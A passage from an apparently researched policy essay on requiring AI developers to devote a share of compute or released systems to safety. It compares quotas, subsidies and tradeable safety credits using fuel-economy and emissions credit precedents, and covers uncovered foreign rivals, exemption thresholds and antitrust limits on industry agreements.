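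The policies differ more when developers differ from one another. Under a quota, a developer that is unusually good at safety research gains nothing by going above 25 percent. Under a subsidy or a funded tax, each additional unit still earns money, so the developer that can do the work most cheaply has a reason to do the most. But a developer with no interest in safety can ignore the subsidy or pay the tax. A government could require a low minimum share from every developer and subsidize work above it, which would also reduce the risk that developers treat the minimum as a maximum.

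A subsidy from general taxation would also need a rapidly growing budget. The 20 extra units in the table cost $3.6 billion a year for a developer of Anthropic's size. If the company's compute spending quadrupled again the next year, the same share would cost over $14 billion. A quota or a funded tax grows automatically with the developer, but legislators would have to approve a larger subsidy every year.

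## Could the rule apply to released systems, with tradeable credits?

A safety share can also apply to released systems. Suppose the law requires a quarter of the systems a developer releases to be certified, meaning that they meet a set of safety criteria. The regulator's choice of what to count largely determines how much a developer must change.

Counting models is the weakest option. A developer with three popular models that fail the criteria can get a quarter of its models certified by releasing a small fourth model that passes. If customers send that model only one request in a thousand, the rule has changed almost nothing about the AI that people use. If the regulator counted requests instead, the developer's certified share would be 0.1 percent. To raise that share, the developer would have to persuade many customers to switch or bring one of its popular models up to standard.

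Other ways of counting are harder to game, but each still has a cheap way round it.

| Share counted by | Cheap way to comply | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Release small models that pass easily | How much people use each model |
| Requests or tokens | Give certified use away, or make its answers longer | How much harm a request could do |
| Compute | Run certified models wastefully | Dangerous models that need little compute |
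| Revenue | Assign more of a package's price to the certified model | Free use |

Compute is probably the best of these for large general-purpose models, since a developer has to pay for any chips it wastes on certified use. But Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow models may have dangerous capabilities while using little compute. A model specialised in designing pathogens might hardly affect a developer's share.

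A share of released systems also leaves out models that the developer uses only internally, such as OpenAI's Astra before its release. The developer can keep training stronger models at full speed, since the rule affects only what it releases. That suits a regulator who wants safer products without slowing capability progress, but it does little about dangers that arise before release.

### Why a better average can mean more harm

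A required share of certified use is an average standard, so it limits the mix of what a developer sells but not the total. *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* (Holland, Hughes and Knittel, 2009) studies a rule of this type, which limits the average carbon content of the fuel that companies sell. Such a rule reduces the output of high-carbon fuel and increases the output of low-carbon fuel. Because low-carbon fuel still causes some emissions, total emissions can rise.

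Like a compute quota, this rule acts as both a tax and a subsidy. It taxes uncertified use to subsidize certified use. Under a 25 percent share, each unit of certified use entitles the developer to sell three units of uncertified use. If the right to sell one uncertified unit is worth 13 cents, each certified unit brings the developer rights worth about 40 cents. A developer in a competitive market will therefore charge more for uncertified use and sell certified use below cost.

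The table works through an invented example in which customers start with 90 units of uncertified use and 10 of certified use, at the same price. An uncertified unit does one unit of harm, and a certified unit does half as much. The two cases differ in how strongly customers respond once uncertified use becomes more expensive.

| | Uncertified use | Certified use | Total use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
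| Before the rule | 90 | 10 | 100 | 95 |
| 25% share, weak response (elasticity 0.5) | 84.5 | 28.2 | 112.7 | 98.6 |
| 25% share, strong response (elasticity 2) | 72 | 24 | 96 | 84 |

In both cases, the elasticity for certified use is 2. When customers respond weakly to the higher price, uncertified use becomes 13 percent more expensive and certified use 40 percent cheaper. Customers cut uncertified use by only 5.5 units and add 18 units of certified use. The average unit is safer than before, but total harm rises because there are so many more units.

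The increase depends on certified systems still doing a good deal of harm. If a certified unit did a tenth as much harm as an uncertified one, total harm would fall from 91 to about 87 even with the weak response. The example also leaves out that real customers would switch from one kind of use to the other, which would help the rule.

A fuel standard can raise emissions, although this was unlikely in Holland and colleagues' simulations of a national standard. But cutting average carbon content by 10 percent cost $307 to $2,272 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, compared with $60 to $868 for an efficient policy that achieved the same reduction. An average standard can't be efficient because it subsidises a product that still does harm, so buyers have too little reason to use less of it. In some cases, the best standard is so weak that it has no effect.

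For AI, extra use also requires more chips. If use rose by 12.7 percent in the opening case, customers would need about 51 units of compute instead of 45. Taking the extra compute from capability research would delay the frontier by about three weeks under Gan's formula. By making some AI services cheaper, a rule could therefore slow capability research slightly even if it does not mention research.

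### Rules that every model must meet

The alternative is to require every covered model to pass. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, uses both kinds of rule. Its fuel-economy standards apply to the average of a carmaker's fleet, so efficient cars can offset inefficient ones, but each car must meet its crash-safety standards. A carmaker can't omit seat belts from one model because another has extra airbags.

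If all 100 units in the example had to be certified, harm would fall from 95 to 50 even if total use stayed the same. Use would probably fall, because developers would have to recover the cost of making every model safer and could no longer use one product to subsidise another. A developer that couldn't get its best model certified would have to withhold it, so customers would lose service.

A per-model rule must define which models it covers, and companies design products to fall into the less strictly regulated category. US fuel-economy rules have long set weaker standards for light trucks than for passenger cars. According to NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), this led carmakers to almost stop making station wagons, which count as cars, in favour of minivans and crossovers, which count as trucks.

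The agency also examined vehicles that qualified as trucks by meeting exactly four of five tests of off-road shape. Of these, 98.9 percent failed the same test, which requires a front end high enough to climb a 28-degree slope, and some could climb only 14 degrees. Carmakers had kept the front low to reduce air resistance and met the other four tests to get the weaker standard. NHTSA was arguing for looser fuel-economy rules when it published this, so it had a reason to stress these failures, but anyone can check the measurements on the cars themselves.

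An AI developer could similarly train a model to score just below a capability threshold, or sell one product as several smaller models. A regulator can make this harder by testing the complete product customers use, including any models that work together inside it.

### Trading credits between two developers

An average standard can also apply to the whole industry if developers can trade safety credits. The credits could be for certified use or for safety research, which is the simpler example.

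Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute, all in capability research, and each must divert 20 units to safety work. Each diverted unit costs the leader 4 and the follower 2, because the leader's research is worth more. Without trade, the leader loses 80 and the follower 40, a total of 120. With trade, the follower can do all 40 units of safety work at a cost of 80 and sell the leader 20 credits. At a price of 3 per credit, the leader pays 60 instead of losing 80, and the follower receives 60 for extra work that costs it 40, so each is better off by 20.

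The industry does the same 40 units of safety work for two-thirds of the cost, but the leader now does none of it. A minimum that each developer must do itself, with no trading, changes the result:

| Minimum each must do itself | Leader's safety work | Follower's safety work | Total cost | Leader's research pace | Follower's research pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no trade) | 20 | 20 | 120 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
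| 10 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 90 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| None | 0 | 40 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The pace is measured relative to the pace before the rule and is proportional to the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes. Over Gan's 18-month period, the leader finishes 1.3 months late without trade, about 0.6 months late with a minimum of 10, and on time with full trade. If frontier capability means what the strongest system can do, full trade adds 40 units of safety work without slowing the frontier.

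With full trade, the follower finishes three months late instead of 1.3, so the leader, which would otherwise have finished at the same time, finishes three months ahead. The follower might refuse to sell because a profit of 20 is poor compensation for losing the race. In a market with few developers, one refusal could leave the leader with nobody to buy from. The regulator could add sellers by letting universities and nonprofits with spare compute earn credits too.

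Developers would also probably trade less than the table implies. The example assumes that the follower's fortieth unit costs no more than its first. If each developer's cost per unit instead rises steadily as it diverts more, at rates that leave the total without trade at 120, trade stops when the last unit costs both developers the same. The leader then does about 13 units and the follower about 27, for a total cost of 107. Most of the saving disappears, and the leader keeps about two-thirds of its safety work even without a required minimum.

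The penalty for missing the target matters as much as the price of a credit. If the fine were 1.50 for each missing unit, both developers would pay it, because even the follower's cheapest unit costs 2. The government would collect 60, and the developers would do no safety work.

### What carmakers' credits were worth

California's zero-emission vehicle mandate closely resembles a safety share for released products. It requires carmakers to hold credits equal to a rising percentage of their sales in the state. They can earn credits by selling cars such as battery-electric ones, or buy credits from companies that sell more of these cars.

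California's method of counting credits made its required percentage misleading. The requirement for model year 2025 was 22 percent, but a long-range electric car earned up to four credits, so a carmaker could comply if cars earning four credits made up 5.5 percent of its sales. California planned to count each car roughly once from model year 2026, when the requirement would start at 35 percent before reaching 100 percent in 2035. Regulators who gave extra credit for an especially safe AI system would create the same kind of gap between the official share and the real one.

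The market was valuable to companies with credits to sell. In May 2025 the US Senate voted to block California's new targets. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan estimated that this would cost Tesla $2 billion in revenue (Fortune, 2025). President Trump signed the measure in June, and California sued.

The federal fuel-economy scheme had a similar market. Since model year 2011, carmakers that beat their standard have been able to sell credits to those that miss it. Carmakers that neither met the standard nor bought enough credits paid a fine that rose with the shortfall. AgriNews (2025) reports that Stellantis paid $190.7 million for model years 2019 and 2020, and that General Motors paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017.

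Tesla earned $2.8 billion from credits in 2024. This is probably its total from every scheme in which it sells credits, including those in California and Europe, although Value the Markets' *Trump's EPA is targeting key vehicle pollution rules* attributes all of it to the fuel-economy scheme.

Electric carmakers sold their fuel-economy credits for less than the fines, since no buyer would pay more for a credit than the fine it avoided (Electrek, 2025). In July 2025 Congress set the fines to zero. The change has no end date, so the fines stay at zero unless Congress acts again (Sidley, *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, 2025). NHTSA applied the change retroactively to model year 2022, for which it had not yet fined anyone.

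The standards remained in law, but carmakers no longer had to pay for missing them. Electrek concluded that this had killed the credit market. The electric carmaker Rivian said it couldn't complete its credit deals because NHTSA had also stopped issuing the letters that confirm whether companies comply. Companies usually keep credit prices private (Safe Climate Campaign, *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022*, 2025), so it is hard to establish exactly how far the credits fell in value.

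NHTSA then signed a final rule in September 2026 that ends the trade itself. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Carmakers can't trade credits that they earn from model year 2028 onwards.
- Credits from 2027 and earlier remain usable for up to five model years after the year in which carmakers earned them.
- The average standard for 2031 drops from 49.3 miles per gallon to 34.9.

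NHTSA expects the older credits to lose much of their value, because weaker standards reduce demand for them and carmakers no longer face a fine. The credits may keep some value in case Congress restores the fines before they expire. The rule took effect on 30 November 2026, according to AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026). California, New York and two dozen other states, counties and cities have challenged it in court. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026) reports that the main carmakers' association is defending it.

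A market in AI safety credits would depend on politics in the same way. A laboratory that specialised in safety work and earned its income by selling credits could lose that income in a single vote, even if the law still officially required everyone to do the work. Investors would foresee this and might not fund such a laboratory without a long-term guarantee.

### Were the credits a hidden subsidy?

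NHTSA opposes credit trading. It argues that makers of petrol cars were paying electric carmakers money that could have been invested in improving petrol cars, and that this subsidised electric cars in a way Congress never intended.

Part of this complaint applies to any average standard with trading. The market lowers costs by having companies below the standard pay companies above it, as the leader does with its payment of 60 in the two-developer example. Such a payment is a fair price if the seller has done something of equal value, and otherwise a subsidy.

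The other part of NHTSA's complaint, about measurement, is harder to dismiss. A multiplier in the formula that converts electricity use into a petrol equivalent gave electric cars very high fuel-economy ratings. NHTSA says these ratings, along with extra credit for features such as efficient air conditioning, earned carmakers more credits than their fuel savings justified. Regulators also included the inflated ratings in the averages they used to set later standards, which made the targets for petrol cars stricter.

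Safety credits would face a similar risk, because many safety benchmarks partly measure general ability. If a regulator gave credits for high scores on these benchmarks, a developer could earn credits by training a stronger model and sell the credits to a rival, which could then do less safety work. A badly designed test wastes one developer's effort even without trade, but trade can also reduce another developer's safety work.

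### A catastrophe does not average out

Credit trading suits fuel economy rules because a gallon saved by one company is as good as a gallon saved by another. US law requires trades to preserve total oil savings, and NHTSA adjusts traded credits to make sure they do. Some harms from AI, such as bad financial advice or leaks of customers' details by chatbots, add up in much the same way. If one developer prevents a thousand extra leaks and another prevents a thousand fewer, the total is unchanged.

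A single system could cause a catastrophe. The earlier trading example can be extended with invented figures. Suppose that without safety work, the leader's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the follower's weaker system has a 4 percent chance, and that every 20 units of safety work halve the chance.

| Minimum each must do itself | Leader's safety work | Follower's safety work | Risk if work protects only the developer that does it | Risk if work protects both |
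|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no trade) | 20 | 20 | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 15.4% | 6.0% |
| None | 0 | 40 | 20.8% | 6.0% |

With no rule, the combined risk would be 23.2 percent. If safety work protects only the developer that does it, full trade therefore removes most of the rule's benefit, even though the industry does just as much safety work.

Adjusting the credits, as is done for fuel, can't fix this. Even if a regulator required the leader to buy ten units of the follower's work for each unit it skipped, the leader's own system would still have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and no work on the follower's system could bring the total risk below that.

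If all the safety work protects both developers, as published methods might, trading credits does no harm. The risk is the same however they divide the work, so the cheaper division is better.

Trade can even lower the risk when the developer with the more dangerous system is the one that does safety work more cheaply. If the follower's system had the 20 percent chance and the leader's had the 4 percent, full trade would lower the risk from 11.8 to 8.8 percent. This case seems less likely, because the leader has the stronger system and more to lose from each unit it diverts to safety. But a careless follower could still have the more dangerous system.

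A sensible rule might therefore let developers trade credits only for published research that others can use. Each developer would still have to test, monitor and secure its own models. But somebody would have to decide which research transfers, and a method that works on the follower's model may fail on a stronger one. A non-tradeable minimum for research would partly protect against misjudging this, with the drawback shown in the earlier table.

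US fuel-economy law has a minimum of this kind. Carmakers must meet a separate standard for passenger cars built in the United States, and they can't use traded credits to meet it. Congress also set a limit of 2 miles per gallon on how much a carmaker can raise one fleet's average with credits from another of its fleets. Both limits show that a credit market can work alongside duties that a company has to meet itself, though neither has anything to do with catastrophes.

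The same problem arises within one company. A developer that offers nine very safe models and one dangerous one may have an excellent average, but customers and regulators can learn little about the danger from it. For severe risks, every model above the threshold has to pass.

If developers could save credits, one might do extra safety work this year and less next year, when its models are stronger. Gan's case for early safety research makes this look attractive, but only if lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones.

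The unit used to count credits matters here too. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute saves credits for 10 units of safety work this year, and its compute grows to 400 units next year. A 25 percent floor would then require 100 units of safety work. The saved credits would cover 10 of those units if they were counted in compute, but 40 if they were counted in percentage points. A regulator that allows saving should therefore count credits in compute, or make them expire quickly.

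### Permit proposals for AI

The proposed AI permit markets described here limit compute and do not reward safety. The safety-credit scheme in the two-developer example is based on the general theory of tradeable permits, and there is no direct evidence of how AI developers would behave under it.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) contains the most detailed permit proposal, which aims to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. Each large company would receive annual allowances for the electricity it uses to run models for customers. Efficient companies could sell or save unused allowances. The proposal excludes training because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a limit on all computing would damage research. It would therefore constrain service to customers but not frontier capability, whereas AI Futures Project's floors protect customers and restrict research.

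In their mathematical model, a company gets better performance from more compute, pays a cost a for each unit, and can sell an unused allowance at a price b. Each unit it uses then really costs a + b, because the company gives up the chance to sell the allowance. The best amount to use is:

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Here k measures how quickly performance improves with compute. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company uses 7.1 units instead of the 10 it would use without the scheme. If it has 10 allowances, it sells the 2.9 it doesn't use.

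Bornstein and Bedi conclude that their scheme provably reduces computing, but their proof takes the price of an allowance as given. If every company were identical and had 10 allowances, all would want to sell and none to buy. The price would fall to zero, and each company would go back to using 10 units of computing. The scheme reduces computing only if the regulator issues fewer allowances than companies would otherwise use.

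The cap that Bornstein and Bedi propose might not limit total electricity use. Each company would receive allowances in proportion to the computing it does, multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per calculation, so a company that serves more customers would receive more allowances. This works much like the average standards that Holland and colleagues studied, and total electricity use could rise while each calculation became more efficient. Bornstein and Bedi describe the same weakness in credit programmes without a cap, where new companies can keep earning credits and total emissions can grow.

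*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a stricter proposal, "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to cap their production of AI chips and robots. Governments would auction production permits, companies could trade them freely, and the public would receive the revenue as a dividend. Because companies would have to buy permits before building anything, the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on existing chips.

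This cap would slow the whole industry's growth in compute and leave companies to decide among themselves who got the chips, but it wouldn't make any of them spend more on safety. A government could combine it with a safety share by requiring each permit holder to reserve a quarter of its new chips for safety research. The government could also discount permits for companies whose models pass a test, though a discount for the best-funded developer might help it buy more compute for capability research.

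Bornstein and Bedi also mention a deposit scheme that comes closer to rewarding safety directly. A company would pay a deposit for its model and get it back with interest if the model had caused no safety problems after a set time. This would give the company a reason to care about the safety of its own model, which tradeable credits may not. But it would also give the company a reason to hide problems until the deadline, and no deposit could be large enough to cover a catastrophe.

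How governments hand out permits affects which companies stay in the market. An auction raises money and gives established companies no free advantage. But Bornstein and Bedi prefer free allowances, because they expect companies would move to countries with weaker rules if they had to pay for permits. Many carbon markets give away permits for the same reason.

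## What happens to total capability when some developers are not covered?

A rule can delay the world's frontier only until a developer it doesn't cover reaches the same capability. If that developer is a few months behind and does its own research, the delay can't last longer than that. If it mostly copies the leader, slowing the leader slows it down too, so the delay can last longer.

The table applies this to two rules, using Gan's formula for the 18-month period of very fast progress. One rule raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent and takes the extra compute from capability research. The other is AI Futures Project's full package, without spillover. The last row draws on *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), where a country follows the leader partly by copying it.

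| Strongest developer outside the rule | Delay to the world's frontier, 25% safety floor | Delay to the world's frontier, full package |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 15.1 months |
| Level with the leader | none | none |
| Two months behind, does its own research | 2 months | 2 months |
| Six months behind, does its own research | 3.0 months | 6 months |
| Six months behind, mostly copies the leader | 3.0 months | 15.1 months |

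If a rule misses one of several equally advanced developers, it doesn't delay the frontier at all, however much it slows the others.

### Work that moves outside the rule

Customers can switch to exempt companies quickly. In the opening case, they lose 20 units of compute if the whole safety share comes out of the compute that serves them. If exempt companies replace 10 of those units with models four-fifths as good, the loss falls to the equivalent of 12 units. But while chips are scarce, exempt companies may have to serve these customers with chips from their own research, which would slow them down as well.

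The rule could move chips to exempt developers or away from them. In the earlier quota example, a developer that could manage with less compute cut its total from 100 units to 75, which would leave 25 for exempt developers. A developer that badly needed compute bought 15 extra units, and if supply were fixed, some of those would come from exempt developers.

Capability researchers who lose access to chips can also move to exempt companies within weeks, and investors can put new money there. The effect on capability would probably be small at first, since new teams still need compute, but it could grow if the rule lasted for years.

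### Followers that copy the leader

AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Chinese developers use algorithms discovered in the United States and train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would have less and less left to copy, so catching up would take longer than the lead suggests.

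Gan writes the follower's pace as:

pace = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. If a follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, about 80 percent of its current progress must come from copying. The share is 94 percent if the follower is four months behind and 58 percent if it is eight months behind. These percentages follow from AI Futures Project's two estimates, and nobody has measured them directly.

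Suppose a safety floor cuts the leader's research pace to 77 percent of what it was, as the move from 50 to 30 percent of compute does. In the simplest version of Gan's model, which ignores the acceleration of research, the follower gradually slows to the leader's new pace. The capability gap shrinks by about 28 percent, and if the leader later halted, the follower would catch up in about 10 months instead of 12. So the rule slows both countries, but it leaves the leader less time for a later pause.

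In the full model, the leader stays ahead as long as it uses at least 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research. This condition is much looser than the 12-month limit on delay in Gan's paper on allocating compute. A leader that stops capability research completely loses its lead in a year, but one that continues slowly can finish 15 months late and still be first.

That conclusion depends on the follower copying the leader. A follower that kept pace through its own research would finish six months after the leader's original date, about nine months before a leader under the full package would finish.

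Governments can make copying harder. IFP recommends that the United States help companies counter distillation and protect their models from theft, and that it tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Neither figure includes the cost of the measures. The measures also involve a trade-off for anyone who wants a worldwide slowdown, because a follower that copies less is less affected when the leader slows down.

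### Would an American floor give up the lead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the AI race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* quotes this as a good statement of the view it opposes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the popular version of that view as "if we don't build it, then they will".

If superintelligent AI brings a decisive military advantage, the United States might never regain a lost lead, and a modest gain in safety might not justify even a small chance of that. The United States might also fail to notice in time that it was losing its lead. China could hide its best systems, and an American government that had spent a year building a regulatory system might be slow to suspend it. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead makes it shorter, which leaves less room for mistakes when AI is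 most dangerous.

AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent, and that China might choose to regulate its own developers. Its most persuasive point is that American developers can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China may have it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when a lead matters most. *Against racing to AGI* adds that international cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of winning the race at much lower risk.

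Measurements of the current gap roughly support AI Futures Project's range. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. That estimate predates most of this year's models and excludes unreleased models on either side.

The case against a 25 percent floor seems weak. The floor delays the leader by about two to four months, which is at most the low end of the estimated lead, even if China copies nothing. If the compute comes from what customers would have used, the lead doesn't shrink, at least until lost revenue limits what the developer can spend on chips. The case against the full package is much stronger, because its 15-month delay is safe only if China depends on American work.

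### Safety when another country keeps racing

An uncovered rival also changes which rule makes people safer. Gan assumes, as before, that the leader's own development has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it goes at full speed, and adds a follower that races throughout and learns about safety half as fast. The safer rule then depends largely on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because it can use its AI to protect everyone, or continues until the follower finishes too.

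| The leader's rule | Risk if the danger ends with the first to finish | Risk if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 25% safety floor, customers pay | 57% | 99% |
| 25% safety floor with 5% for capability research | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

The limit on risk, which looked attractive for a single developer, does worse here than no rule. It slows the leader late in the period, when the follower can draw level with it, so two countries are then running highly dangerous systems instead of one. Compute shares spread the delay more evenly. (AI Futures Project would loosen its risk limit if China sped up, which Gan's version doesn't do.)

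In the right-hand column, an American safety floor achieves almost nothing unless the other country receives the safety results. Gan tests this with a floor that leaves 7.7 percent of compute for capability research. The risk is 90 percent if the follower learns only from its own safety work, and 35 percent if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. This is a strong reason to publish safety results, even though some of them will help foreign developers build stronger models.

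If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27 percent, barely lower than if the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly because it allows longer pauses. If both pause for two years, the risk falls to 7 percent, provided the danger ends once the first country finishes. A leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead.

Each side would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from advancing secretly if its rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent. But compute keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Inspectors must therefore find it sooner, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than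 either country gains from the agreement.

A verified promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research, in effect an international safety share, extends this to about 25 months. The payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so the example shows why agreements might expire but not when.

### Binding one company or all of them

The same problem arises between companies in one country. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of getting the large gain from building artificial general intelligence first, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would harm everyone.

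When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), in its account of the work, explains that a company that drops out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well try to win. This could also explain why companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that covers everyone relieves the pressure to cut corners.

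Gan's model of three competing developers gives an idea of how much more a rule achieves when it covers all of them instead of one. Each developer chooses a constant share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, but each counts only its own third of the danger when deciding how fast to go. The table compares a limit on one developer with the same limit on all three. The delays come from applying Gan's formula to the research shares.

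| Limit on capability research | Rivals' share if only one is bound | Frontier delay, one bound | Frontier delay, all bound | Risk, one bound | Risk, all bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 0.5 months | 10.2 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 0.7 months | 15.1 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 2.1 months | 51 months | 57% | 6% |

One developer's restraint removes about 30 percent of the risk that a common rule would remove, but hardly delays the frontier. Its rivals slow down a little from their starting level of 50 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one company makes a credible commitment. But in Gan's model, when there are three developers, a small act of restraint slows the others only if the winner's prize is more than three times what each surviving company would have anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

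A safety floor works differently from these limits on capability research. A common floor keeps equal competitors level, but each can still choose to race. When Gan requires all three to spend 25 percent on safety, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. By the same formula, the frontier arrives about two months earlier. Risk still falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but it would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept capability research at 50 percent.

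Developers in Gan's model earn nothing from customers, so they take compute away from serving them too readily. Real developers would protect much of that revenue. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, resources can go only to safety or speed, so more safety means less speed. The effect of a real safety floor probably falls between the two models' results. To be sure of slowing the race, a regulator would also need to cap capability research or set a minimum share of compute for serving customers.

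Companies might also slow down without a rule. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge collapses because each developer gains by breaking it. But in Fudenberg and Koh's two-company model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), holding back can be stable if the risk is high enough. If the risk is low, the companies always race. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, so a company's expectations about its rival may decide which one occurs. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, which is a reason for companies to disclose how they use their compute even before any law sets a safety share.

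### Where to draw the line

Laws often exempt small developers because a fixed burden of audits and paperwork could keep new companies out. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Suppose a 25 percent floor applies to every developer with more than 100 units of compute. A developer with 99 units can use them all freely, while one with 101 has about 76 left after its safety work and would have to grow to 132 to have 99 left. Some developers would stay just below the threshold, much as Chinese manufacturers clustered at the thresholds for their tax cut. Applying the floor only to compute above 100 units avoids this, since a developer with 120 would have to set aside only 5 for safety.

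Under either version, a developer could still gain by splitting. A developer with 180 units could become two companies with 90 each, and neither would owe anything. SB 53 prevents this by adding together the revenue of affiliated companies. Outsourcing is harder to stop. A covered developer could pay an exempt laboratory to do capability research and then license the results. To prevent that, the regulator would have to count compute that others use on the developer's behalf, and auditors would need to read the developer's contracts.

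An exempt company's effect on total capability depends more on how far it is behind the leader than on its size. If the mandate delays covered developers by three months, an exempt company that is a year behind can't shorten that delay, but a small one that is nearly level with the leader can cancel it. A regulator could therefore review exempt developers' capabilities regularly and cover any that get close to the frontier.

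Protecting new entrants may also speed up the race. In Gan's model, two developers take 27.7 months to reach the end of the capability scale, three take 18 and four take 14.6. But each newcomer in the model starts with as much compute as the others, unlike a typical start-up.

### Why companies can't simply agree on a share

Competitors who agree to limit what they sell or develop risk breaking antitrust law, and a safety share can look like a limit on either. If every developer takes the compute from customers, they all supply less and prices will probably rise. If they take it from capability research, they all delay their next products. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete on pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. A safety share would promote safety technology rather than hold it back, but like the carmakers' agreement, it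 would restrict competition to develop something new.

A 2026 lawsuit over alleged coordination to slow AI development shows that agreeing on a common safety share carries legal risk. The allegation doesn't establish what a court would allow, but it may lead companies' lawyers to advise against discussing such a share.

In the White House accord of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord sets no compute shares, limit on speed or penalties, but Gan cites a law firm's warning that the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards may still raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law.

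US antitrust law leaves some room for companies to cooperate. The Department of Justice weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards bodies against the harm to competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. An agreement on how to test models for dangerous abilities would probably carry less legal risk than one on how much compute to withhold from customers. Each company could also choose and publish its own safety share without consulting the others, but it would have no assurance that they would follow.

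A legal minimum for safety shares largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another. Congress could instead exempt agreements on safety shares from antitrust law. It would need to keep the exemption narrow, because meetings about compute would also give the largest AI companies a chance to discuss prices and new rivals.
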